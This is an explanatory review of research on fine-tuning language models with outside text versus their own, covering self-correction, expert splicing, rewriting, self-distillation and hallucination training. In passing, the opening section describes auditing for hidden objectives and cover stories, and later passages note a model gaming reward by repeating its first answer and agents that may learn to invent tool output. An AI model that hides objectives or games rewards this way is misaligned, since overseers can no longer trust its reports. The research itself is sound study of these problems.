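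The post gives two error rates for the untrained model, "essentially 0%" in its introduction and 9 per cent in its results. We would expect zero if the researchers counted the same answers they had used to select the questions. Nine per cent would make sense if they asked the questions again, because a model that samples its answers will sometimes miss a question it got right before. If 9 per cent is the correct baseline, training on the model's own errors raised its error rate by about 2 points, and training on inserted errors raised it by 39.

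Part of the difference probably arises because the first set requires little change in the model's behaviour. GPT-4.1 already got these questions wrong on 20 to 60 per cent of attempts, so a set in which half of the answers are its own mistakes resembles what it normally does. Its uncertainty can't explain the inserted errors. The simplest pattern it can learn from them is to answer falsely about half the time, even when it could answer correctly, and the 48 per cent error rate is close to that.

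Chaurasia and colleagues call this a negative result, because the change that protected the model's knowledge also removed most of the benefit. They conclude that SRFT is suitable only for auditing. Li and colleagues had already tried an auditing setup in which the original model does the work and a trained copy answers questions about the transcript. The copy still detected hidden objectives well, with an F1 of 0.90, but its answers were no longer robust to the cover stories.

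### Two explanations that failed

To explain why false answers from outside teach a more general honesty, Chaurasia and colleagues first considered that the model might believe its own mistakes, in which case confessing to them isn't honest from its point of view. To test this, they built two more sets from the model's own errors, matched for difficulty. One used wrong answers that the model gave in only 13 per cent of samples on average, and the other used wrong answers that it gave 65 per cent of the time. If belief were the problem, the first set should have worked better. The two sets worked about equally well for detecting hidden objectives in the tutor tasks, and both worked far less well than inserted errors.

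This doesn't rule out belief. An inserted error is an answer the model never gives, so its belief in that answer is close to zero by design, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the model not believing an answer from the effect of somebody else having written it. The new sets also can't have come from the same range of questions as the main experiment, which left out every question the model got right less than 40 per cent of the time. A model that gives one wrong answer 65 per cent of the time can be right at most 35 per cent of the time.

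The second explanation was that the model had learned a reflex to reject its own answers. To test this, the researchers showed both trained models wrong answers to new questions and asked whether the answers were correct. These included some answers that the model itself gives and some that it never gives.

| Trained on | Rejects wrong answers it never gives (%) | Rejects its own wrong answers (%) |
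|---|---|---|
| Its own errors | 89 | 47 |
| Inserted errors | 89 | 27 |

The first model rejected other people's mistakes as often as the second did, which we would not expect if it had only learned a reflex against its own answers. It was also more likely than the second to disown its own mistakes, yet its honesty generalized less.

Chaurasia and colleagues now suspect that the habit of reporting what one believes is what spreads. The second row fits this idea, since a model that believes its wrong answers and reports its beliefs will defend most of them. The very hard questions in the earlier study also fit, since calling a believed answer true worked better there than correcting it. The two sets with different levels of belief fit less well, because under this idea the less-believed errors should have helped more.

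These results all come from one model, GPT-4.1, and mostly from one training run per version. The test of belief used few examples and a single evaluation. GPT-4.1's weights are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can look for beliefs in its internal activity.

### Mistakes that carry no loss

Most developers who put mistakes in assistant turns want the model to learn to recover from them, so the usual advice is to mask the mistake from the loss and train on what follows. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) masks a wrong first answer and trains only on the critique and the revision. If the critique finds no error, the model learns to stop there. *Agentic-R1* (2025) leaves out everything before the point where a solution turns from wrong to right. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) uses GPT-5.5 as a teacher that edits images over several rounds, and edits that made an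 image worse stay in the context but are excluded from the loss.

*SWE-Lego* (2026) applies the rule to agents that repair software. It searches the transcript for error messages and masks the agent's steps that caused them, except where the agent was deliberately reproducing a fault or running tests. This improved performance by a little over 2 points. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises developers to tag every token with its source so that such masking is possible. It warns that an agent trained on the output of its tools may learn to invent that output.

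Masking isn't always needed. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that it made no useful difference to mask the wrong steps when pretraining models on math problems in which each wrong step is followed by its correction, even when half of the steps contained errors. But these models learned the whole task from such text, whereas a chat model already behaves well, and training it on mistakes can undo that.

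Recovery is worth teaching because models are bad at correcting their own errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured an average "blind spot" of 64.5 per cent across fourteen open models, meaning errors that a model can correct when they come from somebody else but misses in its own output. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent, so the models had the ability but didn't use it. The paper links this to a lack of corrections in the training data. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that earlier work on self-correction had not formally explained the cause.

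### Whose mistakes does the model learn to mend?

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, told it that its solution might contain an error, and asked it to try again. Before it was trained to self-correct, the model did worse on the second attempt because it changed far more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

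The researchers tried two kinds of SFT. The first, called STaR, used conversations in which the model had actually corrected itself. The second spliced one of the model's wrong solutions together with a right solution to the same problem. They compared both with SCoRe, their own reinforcement learning method.

| Training of Gemini 1.5 Flash | First attempt right (%) | Second attempt right (%) | Wrong, then mended (% of problems) | Right, then spoiled (% of problems) |
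|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Its own successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Spliced pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Spliced pairs, plus pairs with both attempts right | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

The spliced pairs mainly taught the model to leave its answers unchanged. When the training data also included pairs in which both attempts were correct, the model never fixed a wrong answer or made a correct one wrong.

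Kumar and colleagues also tracked one model as it trained on spliced pairs. It got steadily better at correcting wrong first attempts written by the original model, even on new problems, but worse at correcting those it was now writing itself. The same thing happened with programming. On a fixed set of faulty programs by another model, PaLM 2, training on spliced pairs raised the repair rate from 47.3 to 59.8 per cent. But when the model revised its own programs, its second attempts went from 3.0 points better than its first to 1.8 points worse.

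The model originally made the errors in the mathematics pairs itself, but they stopped being typical of it as it trained. On-policy text becomes outdated in this way, which is also why regenerated answers were less likely than old ones to damage the models' other skills.

Fresh attempts solve only half of this problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model settled on giving its best answer first and then repeating it, since that earns as much reward on the training problems as real correction. SCoRe works against this in two stages. The first rewards good second attempts while a KL penalty holds the first attempts close to the original model's, so the model can gain only by revising. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

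$$b=\alpha\,(r_2-r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The bonus is α when the model corrects a wrong answer, −α when it changes a right answer to a wrong one, and 0 when it repeats its answer. The gain between attempts fell from 4.4 to 2.2 points without the first stage, and to 2.6 without the bonus.

SCoRe did teach the model to correct more of its own errors, but the gain was modest. The model corrected about 10 per cent of its wrong answers before this training and 14.5 per cent after it. The share of right answers that it changed to wrong ones fell from 30 to about 2 per cent, so most of the improvement in revision came from keeping right answers. Correction improved more in programming, where the model went from wrong to right on 15.2 per cent of all problems, compared with 7.9 per cent before training.

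### A teacher who takes over halfway

A splice can also have a stronger model continue from real mistakes made by the model being trained. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng et al., 2025) adapts DAgger to agents that fix software. The student model starts a task and works for a randomly chosen number of turns, up to 30. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then takes over without being told that another model wrote the earlier steps. In one example, the student failed to find a fault in 29 turns, and Claude then found and repaired it. The researchers kept only the attempts that passed the tests, and they masked the student's turns so that they didn't count toward the training loss.

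| Training of the 32-billion-parameter student | Software faults fixed (%) |
|---|---|
| None beyond its earlier training | 31.2 |
| 3,000 attempts by Claude alone | 36.0 |
| 961 spliced attempts and 2,000 by Claude alone | 40.0 |
| Spliced attempts without the mask | 31.8 |

The student improved clearly with the mask and almost not at all without it. Without the mask, the student also learned to repeat its own useless steps, because a transcript that ends well can contain a long stretch of them. For a similar reason, training the student on its own successful attempts made it much worse. But a student with 7 billion parameters improved from 13.3 to 17 per cent on a different set of faults with or without the mask, and the researchers don't explain why.

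The spliced attempts' advantage over Claude's complete attempts is about 20 problems out of 500, so it could be partly chance. Lauffer and colleagues also counted solved tasks, which doesn't show whether the student had learned to recover. When they had GPT-5 classify the failures, attempts that got stuck in a loop and never submitted a repair made up about 12 per cent before training, 10 per cent after training with the spliced attempts and 9 per cent after training on Claude's attempts alone. Of the failure types GPT-5 identified, getting stuck in a loop most resembles a failure to recover, and the splices gave the student no visible advantage at getting out of loops.

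These spliced attempts also came from a single version of the student, whose errors change as it learns. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system for operating phones that repeats the process as the student learns. A teacher scores each of the student's steps and takes over after an error. As the easy errors disappear, the new training data concentrates on the harder ones.

### Replacing the first wrong step

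Another kind of edit removes the mistake. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 its own failed solution to a mathematics problem together with a correct reference solution. The model had to find its first wrong step and write a better one. On 334 problems that it had failed 128 times each, the model reached a right answer in 1.56 per cent of attempts when it continued from the new step, compared with 0.07 per cent when it continued from the old one.

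Yang and colleagues then trained the model on these edits. The best version computed the loss on the correct steps before the error and on the replacement, but not on the rest of the solution. The resulting model solved 202 of 235 problems at least once. Leaving the earlier steps out of the loss reduced this to 162, and including the rest of the solution reduced it to 111. The researchers had expected the earlier steps to matter, since a model that starts its solution differently may never reach the point where the correction applies. Training also raised the probability that the model gave to suitable corrections on new problems. But the edits remove the error from the text, so the model learns to avoid the error and gets no practice in noticing it.

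In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-32B how to reason, for example in Chinese or without commas. Whenever it broke the rule, an editor changed as few words as possible to correct it, on average less than two tokens, and Qwen continued from there. Before training, Qwen's reasoning followed such instructions 13 per cent of the time. It did so 40 per cent of the time after SFT on the full edited texts, and 87 per cent after training with the correction loss only on the edits.

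The texts were the same, so the mask explains most of the difference. The second version also had a KL penalty on the unedited words, but it beat ordinary SFT even without the penalty. In ordinary SFT, most of the words were Qwen's own, so it could learn little from them, and they outnumbered the corrections so heavily that the corrections had little effect. Making new edits as the model improved raised the figure to 97 per cent. SFT on complete answers by GPT-5 reached 92 per cent, but Qwen's score on Olympiad mathematics fell from 61 to 43 per cent, whereas training on the edits left it at 57 to 59 per cent.

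In a last experiment, Yakovleva and colleagues used such edits to teach Qwen to draft an answer, check it against a rule in the request, and revise it if necessary. The editor always worked on Qwen's latest attempts, correcting faulty revisions and checks that missed an error. Afterwards Qwen went through all three steps in 92 per cent of its responses, but it flagged and revised only 18 per cent of 631 drafts that broke the rule. It succeeded in 62 per cent of those revisions, so it repaired about 70 drafts.

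## How can outside text be taught with less damage?

Training a model only on its own text would avoid most of the harm that another author's wording can do, but some of what the model needs to learn won't appear in that text. A model can't supply the details of an earthquake that happened after its training ended, and if every attempt at a problem fails, there is no correct answer to learn from. A model's own text also contains errors, and in the biography experiment, training on such text did not make a model more truthful.

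Developers therefore look for ways to keep the outside author's knowledge while bringing the text closer to what the model would write. They can rewrite the text before training, search for a version to which the model assigns a higher probability, or have a copy of the model that is given the text teach a copy that isn't. Recall Rewrite has a different aim, since it deletes the claims a model can't recall.

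### Keep, retell or copy

The simplest method uses as little outside text as possible. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied it to about 48,000 mathematics problems with expert solutions. The model first tries each problem ten times. If any attempts reach the right answer, the model trains on one of them, chosen at random. If all ten fail, the model reads the expert's solution and tries ten more times to solve the problem in its own words. It trains on the expert's text only if those attempts all fail too.

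| Training text used | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own correct attempt | 60% | 56% |
| A retelling of the expert's solution | 24% | 34% |
| The expert's solution | 16% | 10% |

For the problems Qwen solved alone, replacing the expert's solutions with its own raised the average log-probability of the text from −184 to −83. For the problems it did not solve alone, where it has most to learn, replacing the expert's solutions with retold versions raised the average only from −281 to −259. These figures are totals for whole answers, so they also depend on length, but they suggest that a retold solution is still largely unlike what Qwen would write.

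### Giving unlikely words less weight

Zhao and colleagues also tried to correct for the remaining mismatch during training. The standard tool is importance sampling, which uses one author's text to estimate an average over another's. If the expert writes answer y with probability q(y) and the model with probability p(y), each expert answer counts with the weight

$$w(y)=\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Suppose an expert uses method A in 99 per cent of solutions and method B in 1 per cent, while the model does the reverse. A solution by method A gets a weight of about 0.01, and one by method B gets 99. In a batch of 100 expert solutions, the weights add up to 100 on average. But the total is only about 1 in the 37 per cent of batches with no method B solution, and 199 in a batch with two. The size and direction of each update then depend on how many method B solutions happen to be in the batch. If the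 expert's split were 60 to 40 and the model's 40 to 60, the total would nearly always be between 90 and 110.

Length makes this worse, because an answer's weight is the product of the weights of its tokens, so small differences multiply.

Ordinary SFT doesn't use these weights, so their instability can't explain the damage SFT does. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly points out that an unlikely word doesn't cause an unlimited update in SFT.

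In practice, Zhao and colleagues used a simplified version, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2025. DFT works token by token and treats the expert's probability as 1, so the weight is the model's current probability p. This changes the push on an expert's token from 1 − p to p(1 − p).

| Model's probability for the expert's token | Push in SFT | Push in DFT |
|---|---|---|
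| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

With DFT, no token can dominate the update, but training barely raises the probability of a name or date that the model has never produced. DFT should therefore work much better for tasks like mathematics, where the model mostly has to choose among steps it already knows, than for teaching new facts.

All the tests were in mathematics. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of problems, in per cent.

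| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 15.4 |
| SFT on expert solutions | 23.2 | 11.4 |
| SFT on the rewritten set | 30.3 | 19.1 |
| DFT on expert solutions | 36.6 | 22.5 |
| DFT on the rewritten set | 42.0 | 24.1 |

Both changes helped, and reweighting helped more. With DFT, replacing only the problems that Qwen could solve alone gave 38.8 per cent, and replacing only those it could retell gave 38.4 per cent. These results don't measure the effect on the models' other skills.

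### Training a rewriter

A retelling may be likely only because the solution is in the prompt. When people use the model, it sees the question alone. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a LoRA adapter to rewrite expert solutions, using reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r=g\,\bigl(1+\lambda_1 r_{\text{likely}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{varied}}\bigr)$$

g is 1 if the final answer is right and a second model accepts the reasoning, and 0 otherwise. The term $r_{\text{likely}}$ is higher when the original model, shown only the question, assigns the rewrite a higher probability per token. The term $r_{\text{varied}}$ rewards rewrites that differ in meaning from the other candidates for the same problem. λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights. If the finished rewriter fails on a problem, the training set keeps the expert's solution.

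| Training of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Mathematics (%) | Other subjects (%) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 45.2 | – |
| SFT on expert solutions | 21.8 | 37.3 | 5.5 |
| Keep, retell or copy | 20.3 | 40.4 | 8.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on the problems | 19.8 | 43.2 | 33.4 |
| SFT on the trained rewriter's text | 21.1 | 43.2 | 45.5 |

The trained rewriter kept most of SFT's gain in mathematics and reduced the drop on other subjects from 8 points to 2. Without $r_{\text{likely}}$, the score on other subjects fell to 39.4 per cent, though about 75 per cent of rewrites passed the check with or without it. The protection therefore came mainly from making the text likely given the question alone.

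About a quarter of the training set was still expert text. Leaving it out lowered the mathematics score to 20.3 per cent and raised the score on other subjects to 43.7, so training on the expert's own words seems to have slightly improved mathematics and slightly worsened performance on other subjects.

Most of the computing time went into training the rewriter, which developers can reuse for the same model. The rewriter trained on mathematics was also used to rewrite medical exam answers. Training Llama on the rewritten answers instead of the originals lowered its score on the exam from 64.8 to 63.9 per cent, but raised its score on other subjects from 35.6 to 43.2 per cent. The largest model in the study had 7 billion parameters. Nobody had checked the second model's judgements of the reasoning against human judgements.

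### Searching for a likelier version

Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, begin by defining the ideal training text. Let C be the set of answers equivalent to the expert's, which for mathematics means those that use its information and reach the right result. The target distribution is

$$p_C(y)=\frac{p(y)\,\mathbf{1}[y\in C]}{\sum_{y'\in C}p(y')}$$

where p is the model's own distribution and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[y\in C]$ is 1 for answers in C and 0 for all others. If the model writes one correct answer with probability 0.0003 and another with 0.0001, and all its other answers are wrong, these two get 75 and 25 per cent.

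A developer could reach this distribution by sampling from the model and keeping the correct answers. That takes too long if the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, so Karan and colleagues use the expert's solution to guide the search:

1. The model reads the expert's solution and writes the first block of its own version.
2. It picks a random point in that text, discards everything after it and writes a new continuation, still with the solution in view.
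3. It scores the old and new versions with the solution hidden, as if it had seen only the question.
4. After ten such rounds, it adds the next block and repeats the process on the whole text so far.

The standard form of this algorithm, Metropolis–Hastings, sometimes accepts a less likely version, with a probability that also corrects for the solution being in view. Given enough rounds, its samples follow $p_C$. To save time, Karan and colleagues instead kept a new version whenever it was more likely than the old one. This turns the sampler into a search for very likely text, so its samples are no longer guaranteed to follow $p_C$ and may be less varied. In their measurements, more rounds still brought the data closer to the model, and accuracy after training tended to rise.

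With their settings, an answer of the maximum length, 1,856 tokens, requires generating about 150,000 tokens, roughly 80 times its length. Developers do this once, before training.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. "Other skills" is the average of MMLU, GPQA and three mathematics tests. (The paper gives 59.7 for the untrained model, but its five scores average 60.3.)

| Training | Chemistry (%) | Other skills after chemistry (%) | Medicine (%) | Other skills after medicine (%) | MMLU after medicine (%) |
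|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 60.3 | 35.3 | 60.3 | 68.7 |
| SFT on expert answers | 61.8 | 52.0 | 44.8 | 35.3 | 61.4 |
| SFT on a single retelling | 61.3 | 55.8 | 45.7 | 51.2 | 57.1 |
| Self-distillation from a demonstration | 61.8 | 56.8 | 46.6 | 50.1 | 55.3 |
| SFT on the searched versions | 66.0 | 58.6 | 45.8 | 51.6 | 52.3 |

On chemistry, the search gave the best result in both columns. Medicine was harder, and the average obscures opposite results on mathematics and general knowledge. SFT on the expert answers cut the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 91.8 to 36.4 per cent, while training on the searched versions left it at 83.3. But the searched versions lowered the model's MMLU score more than ordinary SFT did. The paper doesn't explain why the method that best protected mathematics did worst on general knowledge.

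The text found by the search suits only the model that produced it. When Qwen trained on versions made for OLMo, it scored 57.3 per cent in chemistry, lower than when it trained on the expert's own answers. But a model can still learn to do new things by training on its own versions. After doing so, OLMo solved some chemistry problems it had never solved before, in up to 67 per cent of attempts.

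Rewriting can also introduce errors. Between 4 and 6 per cent of the searched answers no longer matched the expert's result, and an answer with the correct result can still contain a false statement. In one chemistry answer, the expert correctly described oxane as a ring of six atoms. Qwen's version called it a five-membered ring but still used the right formula and reached the right molar weight. In a medical answer about Kawasaki disease, Qwen added that aneurysms can occur in up to 25 per cent of untreated cases, a figure absent from the expert's text. If that figure were false, checking the final answer would not reveal it.

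### A copy that has read the answer

The method in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* has no fixed training text. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives the question x and an expert's demonstration c, with instructions to give an answer of its own. The student receives only the question and writes an answer. As in ordinary on-policy distillation, the teacher then gives its next-token probabilities at every position in the student's answer. The stated objective is

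$$L(\theta)=\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)\bigr)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x,c)}\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and π is the teacher. This is the reverse KL divergence, but the researchers report that the forward version worked better in practice. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. A frozen teacher gave worse results because it couldn't use what the student had learned, while an exact copy of the current student made training unstable.

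The method assumes that putting a demonstration in the model's prompt makes it much better at the task without changing its usual behaviour much. On a task that required choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 42 per cent of the time without a demonstration and 100 per cent of the time with one. The model with the demonstration in its prompt, which serves as the teacher, had a KL divergence of 0.68 nats from the original model, compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the demonstrations with SFT.

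The researchers also taught the model facts it could not have sampled. They collected Wikipedia articles on natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the model's training data ended, and had GPT-5 write questions and answers about them. During training, the teacher was given the article and the answer.

| Training | Fully correct answers (%) | Correct answers to indirect questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
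| None | 0 | 0 |
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| SFT on the questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |

An indirect question might be which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, which no single training question covered. A model can therefore learn new facts well without having to reproduce another author's sentences. The outside text still matters, since accuracy fell to 75 per cent when the teacher was given the article without the answer. The experiments on forgetting used skills rather than these facts, so they don't show whether learning about the new disasters interfered with what the model knew about older ones.

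Self-distillation also taught skills better than SFT and preserved more of the model's long reasoning. When OLMo-3-7B-Think was trained on medical answers without reasoning traces, SFT lowered its accuracy from 31.2 to 23.5 per cent and shortened its responses by 29 per cent. Self-distillation instead raised accuracy to 43.7 per cent and shortened responses by only 9 per cent.

The method used about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and took four times as long. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On science questions, a model with 3 billion parameters did worse than with SFT, while models with 7 and 14 billion did 4 and 7 points better. The researchers also had difficulty turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons first, which suggests that a demonstration can guide a model's existing way of working more easily than replace it.

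Khan and colleagues' method doesn't need a teacher that sees demonstrations. They run ordinary SFT once, save ten checkpoints, and have each checkpoint answer the training questions. They then train a fresh copy of the original model on a mixture of three quarters checkpoint answers and one quarter reference answers. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, this matched SFT on MATH. On a separate science test, the model scored 66.9 per cent before training, 65.4 after this method, and 42.3 after SFT. Training only on the starting model's answers gave 51.4. The checkpoints had already learned some of the outside text, so their answers could pass it on in wording closer to the model's own.

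### One expert answer, six ways

Wang and colleagues use an example to show how the methods differ. The task is to find the greatest three-digit base-8 number that is divisible by 7. The expert takes 777, the largest three-digit number in base 8, converts it to 511 in base 10, divides by 7 to get exactly 73, and converts 511 back to 777.

| Method | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| SFT | The expert's numbered steps, word for word (average loss 0.74) |
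| DFT | The same steps, with little weight on words the model finds unlikely |
| Keep, retell or copy | Its own solution if one of ten attempts gives 777, otherwise a retelling (one direct rewrite had a loss of 0.63), and the expert's steps as a last resort |
| Trained rewriter | The same calculation under six headings, starting with "Understand the problem" (loss 0.44) |
| Search | A version whose parts survived repeated rewriting because they were likelier given only the question |
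| Self-distillation | Its latest attempt, right or wrong, with the teacher's probabilities as the target at each token |

If the student in the last row starts with 888, which isn't a base-8 number, a good teacher will give 777 a much higher probability at that point.

The trained rewriter's version has the lowest loss per token but is also the longest. Restating the question and adding predictable headings lower the average loss, even if the difficult words are no easier to predict.

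These versions all use the expert's method, which the model could already use. Suppose the expert had instead used a shortcut. Since 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, a number in base 8 is divisible by 7 exactly when the sum of its digits is, and the digits here sum to 7 + 7 + 7 = 21. Under the first rewriting method, a model that can solve the problem by conversion would keep its own solution and never train on the shortcut. A rewriter or a search that favours likely text could also replace the shortcut with the conversion, because the final answer would still be right. Self-distillation could teach the shortcut only if the teacher introduced it while continuing the student's attempt.

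The methods check the result, and sometimes whether the reasoning is sound, but not whether the text still contains the expert's idea. Making text more typical of a model can therefore remove the idea that made it worth using. Similarly, in the honesty experiments, GPT-4.1 learned more from inserted errors than from its own.

### Correct answers and persistent hallucinations

Training a model on a correct outside answer may also fail to stop it from making its usual mistake. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, using LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The mistakes they studied were hallucinations, which are statements that contradict the image or have no basis in it. They used DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

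In each training pair, the worse answer was one of the model's hallucinations. In the first round, the better answer was a reference answer from an existing dataset. For the second round, the researchers compared using reference answers as the better answer with using the model's own. To get the model's own, they sampled five answers per question and used a classifier to find one without a hallucination.

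| Training | Hallucination rate, describing images (%) | Hallucination rate, answering questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 61 |
| First round, reference answers | 48.7 | 50 |
| Second round, reference answers | 24.3 | 48 |
| Second round, the model's own clean answers | 13.7 | 34 |
| Second round, own answers without filtering | 19.0 | 65 |

In the last row, the researchers also kept questions where all five answers contained a hallucination or none did. Some of the "better" answers were therefore false, and the model hallucinated more often on questions than it had before any training. The classifier had the reference answer when it judged the model's answers. Outside text still supplied the knowledge, but the classifier used it to check answers instead of the model copying it.

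Yu and colleagues argue that if a model's most likely output is a hallucination, it will still be the most likely after off-policy training. In their example, the wrong token remained the most likely answer to a question after off-policy training but not after on-policy training. The table supports a weaker claim. Training on reference answers more than halved the hallucination rate for image descriptions, though the second round hardly changed the rate for questions.

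The paper also offers a proof of this claim, but the proof shows only that the most likely wrong token stays ahead of any correct token that is *not* the training target. Suppose an image shows two cats, and the model gives "three" a probability of 0.5, "both" 0.3 and "two" 0.2. Training on "two" won't lift "both" above "three", but it can lift "two" above them. The paper also states that the wrong token's lead over the other tokens never shrinks, which its own equations contradict. A small SFT step on "two" reduces the lead of "three" over "both" from 20 percentage points to about 19.

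The proof doesn't depend on who wrote the target, and it uses the SFT loss rather than DPO. The experiment is better evidence. One possible reason for its result is that a reference answer differs from the model's hallucination in style as well as truth, so DPO can train the model to prefer the reference's style. Two answers by the same model differ less in style, so the false statement makes up more of the difference between them.

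### Confidence without the evidence

The papers on these methods report accuracy and retained skills. They don't report calibration or how well the trained models predict their own abilities, and there are reasons to expect problems with both.

A model that retells a solution has seen the answer, but the training text doesn't show this. Wang and colleagues even instructed the model not to mention that it was rewriting another solution. A copy of the model trained on this text, without access to the solution, then learns to write as if it had worked everything out. The same problem arises in the box game, where the expert knew where the prize was and the imitator didn't. Putting the answer in the model's own words makes the text easier to learn but doesn't give the model the missing information.

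Keeping only a model's own correct attempts can instead make it overconfident. If the model solves a problem once in ten attempts, the data contains the same kind of confident solution as it would for a problem the model solves every time. Filtering removes the nine failures, so the data doesn't teach the model to be less sure of the first problem.

In self-distillation, minimizing the reverse KL divergence can make the student overconfident even in its token probabilities, as in the earlier example of a question with two possible answers. Minimizing the forward KL divergence avoids this by averaging the teacher's probabilities, but it could still teach the student to state its choice in the teacher's confident tone.

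*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* reports one failure relevant to self-knowledge. The student sometimes began its answers with phrases such as "Based on the text", although it had been given no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss stopped this without lowering accuracy. This fix removes the false statement, but it doesn't show whether the model still answers as if it had a source.

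Researchers could ask the trained models about other 2025 disasters that were not in the articles, and allow "I don't know" as an answer. This would test whether the models had learned the teacher's confidence along with the facts. A model that had learned both would invent casualties and dates instead of declining to answer.
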